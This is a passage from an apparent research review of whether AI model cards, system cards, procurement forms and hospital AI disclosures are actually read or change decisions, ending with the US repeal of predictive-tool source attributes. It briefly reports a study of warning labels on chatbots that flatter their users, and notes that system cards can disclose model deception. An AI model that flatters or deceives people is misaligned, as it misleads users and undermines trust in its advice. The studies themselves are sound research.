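*What's documented in AI?* reports a rare experiment outside the laboratory, run in November 2022 on Hugging Face, where nobody tells users to read anything. Adding detailed model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

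They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and the whole effect came from the second, smaller batch. Downloads of the 16 models in that batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models went through the same holiday. They also mention the small sample, which seems to explain the mismatch better.

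Because the researchers themselves changed the cards, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. However, they don't report assigning models to the two groups at random, and they call for larger randomised studies. A causal effect is plausible but far from established. If there is one, it may arise only because a fuller page makes a model look better maintained.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80%. Popular models had longer cards with more code examples and more links. This doesn't show that the cards made the models popular, because developers have more reason to document a model that is already popular, and good developers may build better models and also write better cards. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found a weak positive correlation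 between the completeness of a model's card and its performance, which fits the second explanation. Wu and colleagues also point out that download counts include automatic retrievals by software, which doesn't use the card.

### Information at the moment of choice

Two experiments from 2026 tested disclosures short enough to fit on a screen and had very different results. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people to choose between a large language model and a smaller, more efficient one. Showing the models' energy consumption multiplied the odds of choosing the smaller one by more than 12. For example, if 20% of people would have chosen the smaller model without this information, multiplying the odds by 12 would raise that share to 75%.

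This is the clearest case here of a disclosure changing a choice, and it supports the view of Fung, Weil and their colleagues that information works when it fits into a decision people are already making. But people who picked the small model reported lower satisfaction and quality, which Klesel and Messer attribute to a placebo effect from the "eco-friendly" choice.

The other experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested warnings about chatbots that flatter their users. The 2,610 participants discussed a real personal dilemma with such a chatbot and saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe labels. The two stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed people. The mildest label, which only disclosed that the system was an AI, made no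 detectable difference.

One possible reason for the contrast is that people who saw the energy figures could immediately pick an alternative, while people who saw the warning labels were asked to discount advice as they were listening to it. A system card could resemble either case, depending on whether the reader is choosing a model or already has one.

System cards rarely offer anything as easy to compare as energy use. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Their tool flags such problems and has separate views for researchers and policy readers. They refined it through interviews with 12 people, but a trial would be needed to show whether buyers who use it choose differently.

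### Reading with an AI assistant

There appears to be no published trial of people reading system cards with a language model's help, but experiments on other documents suggest how to run one. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) had participants read texts of about 500 words with an AI assistant and then answer six multiple-choice questions on each. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) had participants write an essay from a set of documents, with a chatbot that answered questions about them and linked to its sources.

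A trial with system cards could randomly assign people to use the card alone, an assistant alone, or both, and ask them questions that have right answers. For example, a question might ask which of Claude Haiku 5.5's prompt-injection figures applies to a company that wants the model only for coding. Such questions would identify readers who are fluent but mistaken, and who could have scored highly in the email experiments.

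### Would anyone open it?

Apart from the download study, all these experiments showed participants the information directly. Bogucka and colleagues paid participants about $12 an hour and checked that they were paying attention. This is a sensible way to test whether people can use a document, but it skips the step of choosing to open it, where most potential readers of software licences dropped out. If a card would improve the decisions of 20% of those who read it, but only 5% of buyers open it, it improves 1% of buyers' decisions.

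A field experiment could measure whether people open a system card and whether it changes what they buy. A large purchasing office could randomly divide its upcoming AI purchases into three groups. Staff handling the first group would get no message, those handling the second would get a general reminder to consider safety, and those handling the third would get the same reminder with a link to the system card. The office would record who opens the card and what they buy. The first group would show how many people open cards unprompted. Comparing the other two would separate the effect of the card from the effect of the reminder.

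Let *p*₁ be the share of staff who open the card when the reminder includes the link, and *p*₀ the share who do so after the general reminder. Let *y*₁ and *y*₀ be the shares of purchases in those two groups that require a person to approve the AI's actions. The estimated effect of opening the card, among people who open it only because of the link, is

(*y*₁ − *y*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

If the link raises opening from 10% to 50%, and approval requirements rise from 20% to 24%, the estimate is 4/40, or 10 percentage points. This assumes that the link affects purchases only by getting people to open the card, and that it doesn't put anyone off opening it.

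Such a trial would need about 1,700 purchases in each of the two reminder groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 24%, and more if colleagues influence one another. Few companies make that many AI purchases, but a government purchasing portal or a cloud marketplace might handle enough. With even more purchases, half of the links could lead to a two-page summary instead of the full card, to test whether a shorter document still has an advantage when reading it is optional.

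## Interviews: what buyers, officials and campaigners say

In experiments, researchers give people a document and watch what they do with it. Interviews can cover what comes before and after, such as whether a buyer asks for the document and what happens when its answers are vague. There appears to be no published interview study of buyers who read frontier developers' long system cards. The closest evidence concerns a much shorter form that American cities and counties use when they buy AI products.

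### Twenty-three questions for vendors

US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to share tools for managing AI, and more than 600 public bodies now belong to it. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for companies that want to sell AI to a government. They cover what the product is for, what data went into it, how well it performs and how the company manages risks. The coalition keeps completed forms in a registry that agencies can search. In practice, vendors have to submit a form before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

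*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) combines interviews about the form with an analysis of 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. The researchers interviewed 19 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Nine came from vendors and ten from public agencies, including procurement specialists, privacy officers and IT managers.

Two of the researchers scored the forms using a rubric that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, had published for judging how open vendors are about AI sold to governments. They gave each form a 1 (little or no relevant information), 2 (partial) or 3 (substantive) on each of four topics. They scored the forms separately, then resolved disagreements through discussion.

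Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for and where it shouldn't be used, with 16 of the 39 forms getting a 3. They did much worse on training data, where 22 forms got a 1, ten got a 2 and seven got a 3. One vendor wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Even the answers that got a 2 left large gaps. The vendor of a tool for reviewing building permits said it had used old project files from city permit offices, but didn't say which cities.

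Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but had no number for it. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A chatbot with that accuracy would get 1,000 of every 10,000 answers wrong, and a city would want to know whether those were about library opening hours or eviction deadlines. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so an agency couldn't easily compare two products.

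Two experts scored the forms by trying to read each one as a public official might, but they did not watch any officials reading. The finding about missing test results holds for any reader, however skilled, because nobody can use results that a form leaves out. It is less clear how typical the 39 forms are, since hundreds of vendors have used the FactSheet.

### Three purposes for one form

Both vendors and agency staff described three purposes for the form, and an answer that suits one of them can be useless for another.

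Some vendors used the forms to promote their products. The registry works as a marketplace, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer sees, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. When asked about performance, some vendors gave business results, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. Some officials wanted this information. One cared only about how the software would solve the agency's problem, not how it worked. Buyers can reasonably ask about time savings, but those figures don't show how often the reports contain mistakes.

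Interviewees also wanted the form to help agencies judge quality. Agency staff asked where training data came from, whether the product would keep learning from the city's data, and whether it put women and people of colour at greater risk. Most vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would help good products stand out. But both groups admitted that many agencies have nobody who can interpret detailed technical answers.

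Since the forms rarely contained enough information to judge quality, agencies often relied on security certifications, mainly SOC 2 and ISO. For a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. For an ISO certificate, an outside auditor checks the company's practices against an international standard. Unlike the FactSheet, both give officials an outsider's verdict that takes little expertise to read. But a company that protects its data well can still sell a chatbot that gives wrong answers, and Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certification covers bias or how a model behaves. Michael Power described a similar pattern in auditing.

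The remaining purpose was to start a relationship. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that had done its best with the form because it knew the city wasn't trying to catch it out. The vendor's answer wasn't perfect, but the two sides could work from it.

Vendors gave several reasons for being vague. Many assumed that anything they told a government would become public under freedom-of-information laws and that competitors would then read it. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". Many also build their products on models from companies such as OpenAI, and could not describe training data they had never seen. Several suggested adding a standard list of common models to the form so that vendors could select the one they used.

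A vendor selling to a city could attach the frontier developer's system card for the underlying model. The card would supply test results that the vendor doesn't have. It would be less help with training data, which developers describe only in outline, and it couldn't show how the product performs once the vendor has added its own data and instructions. An agency that received a long card with a vague form might be no better off.

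Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form is still useful if agencies use it to start a discussion with vendors and stop expecting it to settle whether a product is good. It gives both sides a common vocabulary, and agencies can follow up on missing or vague answers. One vendor, asked about conditions in which its product performs badly, wrote that this would "totally depend on the use case". An agency could reply by describing its own use case and asking for relevant results. Another vendor relied on mandatory human review to deal with bias, so an agency could ask what those reviews involve. The researchers recommend adding independent audits, trial runs and other tests, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone.

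The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the forms have gaps. Interviewees described useful conversations, but it's not possible to tell from their accounts how often a vague answer led to a follow-up question, how often the follow-up changed a contract, or whether a phone call would have worked as well. Prompting a conversation is also a very easy test to pass, since even a blank answer can prompt a question. A better test would compare purchases in which the agency sent the form before the first meeting with similar purchases in which it didn't, and count the contract terms that changed. A city that demanded a safeguard because of something a vendor had written would be making instrumental use of the form.

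The researchers volunteered in the coalition, attended its meetings and presented early findings to its members. This may have made them more sympathetic to the form, though they still reported poor scores. Eight of the nine vendors they interviewed came from organisations of 50 people or fewer, far smaller than frontier developers. A small company may be vague because it can't afford a lawyer or a proper evaluation, but Anthropic and OpenAI can afford both.

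### Purchases that never reach the form

A form can affect a purchase only if somebody asks for it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and found that in many AI purchases nobody asks. Three of the four researchers on the FactSheet study also worked on this one, so the two aren't fully independent.

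In a full competitive purchase, a city publishes its requirements, vendors send proposals, and staff score them. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten employees gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as its team and project plan, then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration. Cities that use the FactSheet add its questions at the proposal stage. Most of the cities planned to adopt only the questions and contract terms they thought most important.

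Cheap products usually avoid all this. Employees can often buy software below a certain price with a government payment card, and a free service may need no approval. Cities can also join a contract that another government has already signed, often without renegotiating it. An IT leader in one city said his department had little oversight of purchases below the threshold and often learned of them only afterwards. Another city sent everything, including donations, through a central review.

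The price threshold matters a great deal for system cards because purchases below it may not be reviewed. City employees often get ChatGPT free or for a small subscription, so it may skip review. Yet OpenAI's system card applies to ChatGPT more directly than to almost anything else a city buys, because ChatGPT is a frontier developer's own product. A better card wouldn't get it reviewed, but a rule requiring review of cheap AI tools might.

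Officials who did talk to vendors often didn't know what to ask. Johnson and colleagues heard several accounts of vendors that gave basic information only on request. When officials didn't ask questions, salespeople gave demonstrations instead. One team bought a chatbot without ever discussing with the vendor whether it might make things up. A procurement specialist worried that she couldn't protect her city from risks she didn't understand. A list of good questions would have helped these officials, which is an argument for the FactSheet even if vendors' answers are disappointing.

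Documents may also matter more to a city than to a company that can try out a model for a week. The cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a paid system, so they had to rely on what the vendor told them. Employees in several cities later regretted the terms, after the system had caused harm.

Whether anyone asked about risk depended heavily on which roles already existed in the city government. An employee in a city with an established privacy programme asked vendors how they chose their training data and whether people had consented. In cities with no privacy or surveillance policy, employees spoke much more favourably about AI for policing. This fits Fung, Weil and their colleagues' account of when disclosure works. Three of the seven cities had a separate AI review, and one of them built it into its purchasing software so that few AI systems could avoid it.

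Some employees described rejecting a product or negotiating safeguards after noticing warning signs. Johnson and colleagues credit the purchasing process for this, rather than any particular document. These cases still show that information about risk can change what a city buys if it reaches someone with the authority to reject a purchase.

The researchers recruited interviewees through their professional contacts and asked those people for introductions, so the sample tilted towards large cities. Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel unprepared, so the average American town is probably less prepared than these results suggest. The FactSheet study cites similar evidence in 2018 work by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that they consistently lacked basic information about the algorithms they were using. Federal agencies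 and companies buy under different rules and often have more staff for the job.

### What lawyers and campaigners saw

Campaigners and lawyers read a developer's documents to find out whether a product could hurt somebody, rather than to choose one. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 13 people from civil-society organisations and six legal experts for *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* Sixteen of the 19 were in the United States.

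Each session lasted an hour. Participants first described what they would want an ideal document to tell them. They then picked one of five kinds of company document: Google's model cards and data cards, Microsoft's datasheets and transparency notes, and Meta's system cards. They talked through their reactions as they read a completed example. The Meta example explained how Instagram chooses posts for a user's feed. Finally, participants discussed how companies could do better.

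The interviews took place between July and October 2023, before today's long cards came out. OpenAI's GPT-4 card was already out but was not among the choices.

Participants thought the documents were worth having, but described four barriers to using them to protect the public:

- **Users come second.** The documents covered a model's data and accuracy more than what happens when somebody uses it. One researcher, reading about face recognition, objected that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better".
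- **Companies show off their best models.** Participants expected a company to document polished, low-risk systems and keep quiet about the ones that most needed outside scrutiny. They thought company lawyers would resist any written admission of a known harm.
- **Transparency takes the place of change.** One participant said that politicians and campaigners ask for transparency because it annoys the fewest people. Another read Microsoft's list of limitations for software that judges the mood of a text, and thought them so serious that listing them wasn't enough to justify selling it.
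- **Responsibility moves to the user.** Some participants took Microsoft's notes on the choices that customers make as a way of blaming customers for whatever went wrong.

Several people wanted information that companies rarely publish, such as who chose the problem the model should solve, how the company rewarded its staff, and what it paid the workers who labelled its data. They also wanted to see documents for unfinished models, while there was still time to influence the models.

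This study comes closer than most interviews to observing people read, because participants reacted to a real document as they went through it. That makes their complaints about missing content somewhat credible. For example, a participant who read Meta's card could see that it listed only some of the rules for choosing posts. The same person suspected that Meta had picked the most harmless rules, but this was a guess, as were most of the claims about why companies publish these documents. Because the researchers supplied the link, the study can't show whether participants would have opened any of the documents in their ordinary work.

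All three researchers did the work at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. Kawakami and colleagues think those who did take part were therefore unusually sympathetic to company efforts. If so, the participants' criticism is more striking.

The barriers apply unevenly to frontier system cards. The complaint about users is probably more serious now, since few people affected by a model will find what they need in a long technical card. The complaint about showing off fits less well, because frontier developers' cards usually cover every major release and can be frank about problems such as deception by the model. But the public card comes out with the model, which is too late for the early comments that participants wanted to make. One attorney suspected that companies used their documents to prevent stricter laws. That would be symbolic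 use, and confirming it would require evidence from the lawmakers.

### What readers of test results find missing

Two more sets of interviews concern the results of AI evaluations, which make up much of a modern system card. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts and used the eight interviews that were on the record. Most of the eight design, run or write up evaluations. The interviewees said that other evaluators use the reports more than policymakers do, which is the most direct statement in any of these studies about who reads the results. Policymakers, they said, have little time or technical background and often read the reports only "at a high level".

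The claim about how policymakers read is believable, but it rests on two interviewees, a policy researcher and someone who supported operations at an outside evaluator. Their accounts are informed but secondhand. The study also interviewed one policymaker, from a government body, but doesn't cite that interview on this point.

The interviewees were a better source on their own work. They said people judge an evaluator informally, by reputation and past reports, because the report itself often omits who did the testing and on what terms. Staufer and colleagues looked for such omissions in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only three gave any details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison. Seven specified the evaluators'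 access to the model or their other resources. None stated what changes would make the results out of date.

These omissions can change what a reader should conclude. A finding of no dangerous capability means much less if the outside tester had three days with a restricted version of the model than if it had two months with full access. An evaluator at a frontier developer attributed the omissions to lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show the quality of the work.

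Reuel and colleagues asked similar questions in interviews with 12 people between February and April 2026, to help design their Evaluation Cards tool. Five had policy roles, and three of those also ran or led evaluations for governments. All five said policy readers need clear conclusions because they don't have time to piece together the technical details. All five also wanted to know whether the developer or somebody independent had reported a result. Nearly all the technical interviewees worried about whether anyone else could repeat a test, and people in both groups doubted that scores from different sources were comparable.

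The published record supports them. In the tool's collection, 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one setting that another tester would need, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. For 98.2% of model-test pairings, only one organisation had published a score. When a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same pairing, the outsider gave more of the settings, but still only about a sixth on average. Even with a technical adviser, a policymaker would struggle to check most of these numbers. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the same tool, advises officials to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

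Interviewees liked the tool, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. Their praise is weak evidence, because the team recruited them through its own networks and asked them about its own product. Their complaints about existing reports are more credible, because they match the data and the earlier interviews. However, Reuel worked on both studies, which makes the agreement between them slightly weaker evidence.

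### Asking policymakers directly

There appears to be no published survey of whether policymakers read system cards. Some surveys of policymakers cover other questions about AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy. Of those surveyed, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll of Ohio's state legislators, which had six questions on AI use and policy and received 40 replies.

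The Penta figure also makes the question harder to answer. An official who asks a chatbot about a model's risks may get an answer that draws on the system card and still truthfully say they have never read it.

*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) has already proposed short, plain-language cards because policy leaders have little time. This may well be right, but shorter cards would help only if length is what stops officials from reading them. A survey could establish whether it is, or whether officials have no decision to make that a card would help with.

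A survey would have to allow for people who claim to have read things they haven't. One way is to include a card that doesn't exist. If a share *r* of officials say they have read the real card and a share *q* say they have read the invented one, the true share of readers is roughly

(*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

This assumes that everyone who has read the real card says so, and that people who haven't read it claim to have done so at the same rate as people claim to have read the invented one. If 30% say they have read the real card and 10% say they have read the invented one, about 22% have actually read the real card. The survey could then ask those who say yes what they were trying to decide at the time and which result they used.

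Interviews can't supply that percentage. If five of the ten agency staff in the FactSheet study had said they read every form they received, the true share among all such staff could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, even if the researchers had picked the ten at random. Interviews are much better for finding out whether a practice exists. A habit shared by one official in five has an 89% chance of coming up at least once in ten random interviews. So we can reasonably believe that some agencies fall back on security certifications, but we can't estimate how many.

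None of these researchers did pick people at random:

| Study | People interviewed | How the researchers found them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | 9 from vendors, 10 from public agencies | Starting with active participants in the coalition that wrote the form |
| Johnson and colleagues | 19 employees of 7 cities | Professional contacts, then introductions |
| Kawakami and colleagues | 13 from civil society, 6 legal experts | Organisations' websites, then introductions |
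| Staufer and colleagues | 10 evaluation experts, 8 of them used | Direct approaches to people known for their expertise |
| Reuel and colleagues | 12 evaluators and policy staff | The researchers' own networks |

People who agree to an hour-long interview about AI documentation probably read more of it than their colleagues do. This bias should make reading look more common than it is, so it is unlikely to explain the signs of light use in these interviews. It may explain some of the complaints about quality, because specialists notice missing test settings and undisclosed contracts that an ordinary buyer would never look for, and a buyer with simpler needs might be satisfied with much less.

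## Two legal mandates whose use was checked

When a law makes a whole industry publish the same information, researchers and officials can check how it is used on a larger scale than interviews with a few people allow. This has happened at least twice with AI documentation. A US federal agency required a kind of model card for predictive tools in hospital software, then repealed the rule after deciding that nobody was reading the cards. New York City required employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software, and academics and state auditors later looked for the results. Both laws cover narrower products than the frontier models that system cards describe.

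### A label inside the hospital record

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme, voluntary for developers, for the software that holds patients' records. But hospitals and doctors need certified software to join a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having it, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A change to the certification rules therefore affects almost the whole market.

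In late 2023 ONC finalised a rule, HTI-1, with the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). A predictive tool learns relationships from past data and applies them to a new patient. It might warn that someone is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or estimate the chance of a patient returning to hospital within a month. A reminder based on a fixed guideline, such as booking a follow-up within 12 weeks, doesn't count as predictive.

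From January 2025, developers had to give users of certified software 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about medicine and AI, gives a summary of what these covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- what it was for, and for which patients
- its known risks and limits
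- the data it had learned from
- how the developer had validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Users also had to be able to record and change the attributes. Developers had to manage the risks of their predictive tools whether or not anyone looked at the attributes.

In its information sheet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC promised doctors and nurses access to information on how the tools were developed and tested and how to use them. ONC also expected hospitals to consult the attributes when deciding whether to adopt a tool. It estimated that this would lead hospitals to choose more accurate sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. The estimate depended on instrumental use, since a hospital that read the attributes but bought the same tool it would have bought anyway would save nothing.

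### Four reasons for repeal

On December 29, 2025, less than a year after the attributes reached hospitals, the agency proposed to abolish them. Its case takes up about a page of ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a long proposal to cut certification requirements. (ASTP/ONC was the agency's name at the time.)

Software developers had told the agency that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients. The agency said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one, or that the rule had improved care, for example by prompting a hospital to drop an untested algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to think the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to adopt or use a tool.

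The agency also argued that the forecast savings weren't materializing. It had found no published research showing that the attributes helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it better.

The agency also accepted developers' complaint about unequal treatment. Makers of certified record software had to disclose how their tools worked, while other technology companies selling similar tools to hospitals did not. The agency said it lacked the legal power to treat them all alike.

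Finally, the agency wanted to promote innovation, and developers had told it that the requirements were burdensome and held innovation back.

The agency was also under political pressure. It cited a January 2025 executive order from President Trump that told officials to review rules made under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden's order, but said that many of its aims had matched that order. With instructions to deregulate, the agency might have repealed the rule even if hospitals had been reading the cards. If so, its point about readers was a symbolic use of evidence, meaning that it served to justify a decision made for other reasons.

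### California's reply

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected in a letter of February 27 (California Department of Justice, 2026). He argued that an executive order couldn't justify the repeal by itself, and responded to each of the four reasons.

Bonta's evidence on readership came mainly from an inquiry that the department opened in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they buy. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and reported that vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Some removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether this reduced bias. Providers also told the department that they wanted clear and comprehensive information from vendors.

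The inquiry is decent evidence of a need for the attributes but much weaker evidence of their use, because it began more than two years before they appeared and Bonta doesn't describe a hospital that consulted one. Bonta also doesn't say how many hospitals answered. The finding about trust could even count against the attributes, because a hospital that takes a vendor's word on bias might trust the vendor's model card just as readily. Still, a card at least contains specific claims that somebody could check later.

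Bonta then cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected over 150 responses from members, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. They particularly supported public disclosure of a model's limits and risks, and testing for bias in real use.

This doesn't answer the agency's point. The respondents belonged to an organisation that promotes responsible AI, and they included vendors and academics as well as hospitals. They rated how important transparency was but didn't report whether they had opened a source attribute. In the surveys of heart specialists, far more knew about a report than acted on it, and approving of disclosure in general takes even less effort than knowing about a particular report.

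Another of Bonta's examples is more persuasive. The coalition had designed its own model card and deployed it in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. (Bonta dates this to later in 2025, but the blog post cited for it is from March 3.) Health systems that adopt a card without being legally required to presumably expect someone to read it. Adoption alone doesn't show whether anyone read the card or whether it changed a purchase.

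Attorney General Bonta replied that the agency's only evidence for the missing benefits was the absence of supporting research. Bonta responded to the concern about unequal treatment by saying that certified software is so common that its standards affect the whole industry, so the agency shouldn't lower them to match the least regulated competitor. Bonta also argued that trustworthy tools would spread faster, and that the agency had listened to developers while ignoring providers and regulators.

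The strongest part of the letter concerns Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids healthcare providers to discriminate. Its regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age and similar characteristics as inputs. A compliance officer would have an obvious reason to check a model card for this information. Fung, Weil and their colleagues think a disclosure has to fit a decision that its readers already make, as it would here. The agency could also have consulted compliance officers.

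Bonta also wrote that the attorney general's office, as a healthcare regulator, valued the transparency. California is thus a nominal reader speaking for itself, which is unusual, but the letter gives no case in which the office used an attribute.

Bonta's examples of biased tools show how hard it can be to spot a fault from a description. Researchers reported in *Science* in 2019 that a widely used algorithm was far less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need, and Black patients' costs tended to be lower because they had less access to care. A card stating that the tool predicted costs might have alerted a careful reader, but the reader would still have had to see why that mattered, and measuring the harm took an analysis of patients' records.

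### What missing evidence shows

The agency's phrase about a single doctor, nurse or administrator means that there was no public evidence of anyone opening an attribute, not that nobody had opened one. How much this tells us depends on whether any use would have left public evidence.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that hospitals were using the attributes and that they weren't. Let *d* be the chance that real use would have come to public notice within the year. After a year of silence, the probability that nobody was using them is

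1 / (2 − *d*)

If any use had a 90% chance of becoming public (*d* = 90%), the lack of public evidence of use raises the probability of no use from 50% to 91%. If *d* is 10%, that probability rises only to 53%.

The lower figure for *d* seems much more realistic. Nurses who open a screen in a hospital's software leave no public record, nor do committees that look up a tool's training data before a meeting. Academic studies of a new requirement often take more than a year to appear. The companies that built the screens were best placed to count how often people opened them, but the agency cited no such counts. Its source for the statement about clinicians was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, a trade body for developers of record software, written less than four months after the attributes became available. The developers' report may well be right, but they had an interest in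 it because they bore the cost of the rule.

The agency had numbers for other requirements in the same proposal, but no equivalent for source attributes. Of 707 certified products, only 35 were certified for sending summaries with privacy tags and 54 for exchanging care plans. These figures measure how many developers took up a feature rather than how many people used it, but anyone can look them up and argue about them.

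The AMIA (2026), an association of more than 6,000 specialists in medical information, raised this problem in its comment on the proposal. It asked what literature review or monitoring had led the agency to its conclusion. Without an answer, it argued, nobody could tell whether the requirements had failed or the agency hadn't measured them properly. It considered the repeal premature after less than a year, particularly since developers had already paid to build the system and now only had to pay to maintain it.

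The agency's position has some merit. A rule that costs money needs some justification, and supporters can't defend it forever on the grounds that nobody has checked whether it is used. The public comment period also improved the evidence. Hospitals and campaigners who wanted to keep the rule had two months and a strong incentive to produce an example of someone using an attribute, so a lack of examples at that stage is stronger evidence of disuse than it was before. AMIA stated that health systems request and review model cards when they consider buying AI, which is relevant testimony from people who work in the field. But neither AMIA nor Bonta, in discussing the cards, named a hospital that had rejected or changed a tool because of one. Some use seems likely, but there is no good evidence that it was common or that it altered many decisions.

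The agency could have settled much of this by asking 300 randomly chosen hospitals whether anyone there had consulted a source attribute when choosing, restricting or switching off a tool. If all 300 had answered accurately and none had reported doing so, that would have been real evidence of non-use, because the agency could have been 95% confident that the true share was below about 1%. (With no cases in a random sample of *n*, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.)

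### Which readers to count

AMIA's more basic objection was that the agency had looked for the wrong reader. In AMIA's account, transparency mainly helps a health system judge a tool through its AI governance process and then tell its staff when to rely on it. It isn't usually meant for an individual clinician at the bedside.

Counting readers can greatly understate a card's effect. In a hospital with 2,000 doctors and nurses, one member of the purchasing committee might read that a sepsis tool was trained only on data from adults, and the committee might then refuse to install it on the children's ward. A usage log would suggest the card had failed, because only about one employee in 2,000 had opened the attribute, but the decision would cover every child the hospital admits.

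The critics were slightly unfair to the agency on this point. It had mentioned administrators as well as doctors and nurses, and it rejected the idea that the information was valuable to healthcare organisations as well as individual professionals. But its only positive evidence of non-use was the developers' report, which was about clinical users during care. It had no such evidence about purchasing committees.

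It also made some sense to count clinicians, because the agency itself had told them the information was for them. They may value having access to it even if they don't read it. AMIA reported that its physician members wouldn't trust an AI tool without at least the opportunity to see how its makers trained it, even though they might not always look. On this view, even an unread card is of some use because it reassures doctors that somebody could check, but that reassurance is justified only if somebody does.

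AMIA also cited a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians rated as useful information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. Together with the developers' report, this suggests that doctors like the idea of having such information but don't look it up during a shift.

The rule could also have affected the developers who write the disclosures. A developer that has to state how it validated a tool might validate it more carefully, or decide not to release it. The agency had no public evidence that the rule had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm, but companies would not normally make such a decision public. A study of this effect would also have to separate it from the effect of the risk-management duty, which started under the same rule.

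### How the final rule answered its critics

The agency received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association, which represents many of the organisations the attributes were meant to help, asked the agency to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some commenters made the same point as AMIA, that the real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams.

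The comments had some effect. The agency had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but removed only 14 in the final rule, which it published on October 28, 2026. It still dropped the model card requirements. From December 28, 2026, developers no longer have to supply source attributes or carry out the related risk management. Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that they also no longer have to review either regularly.

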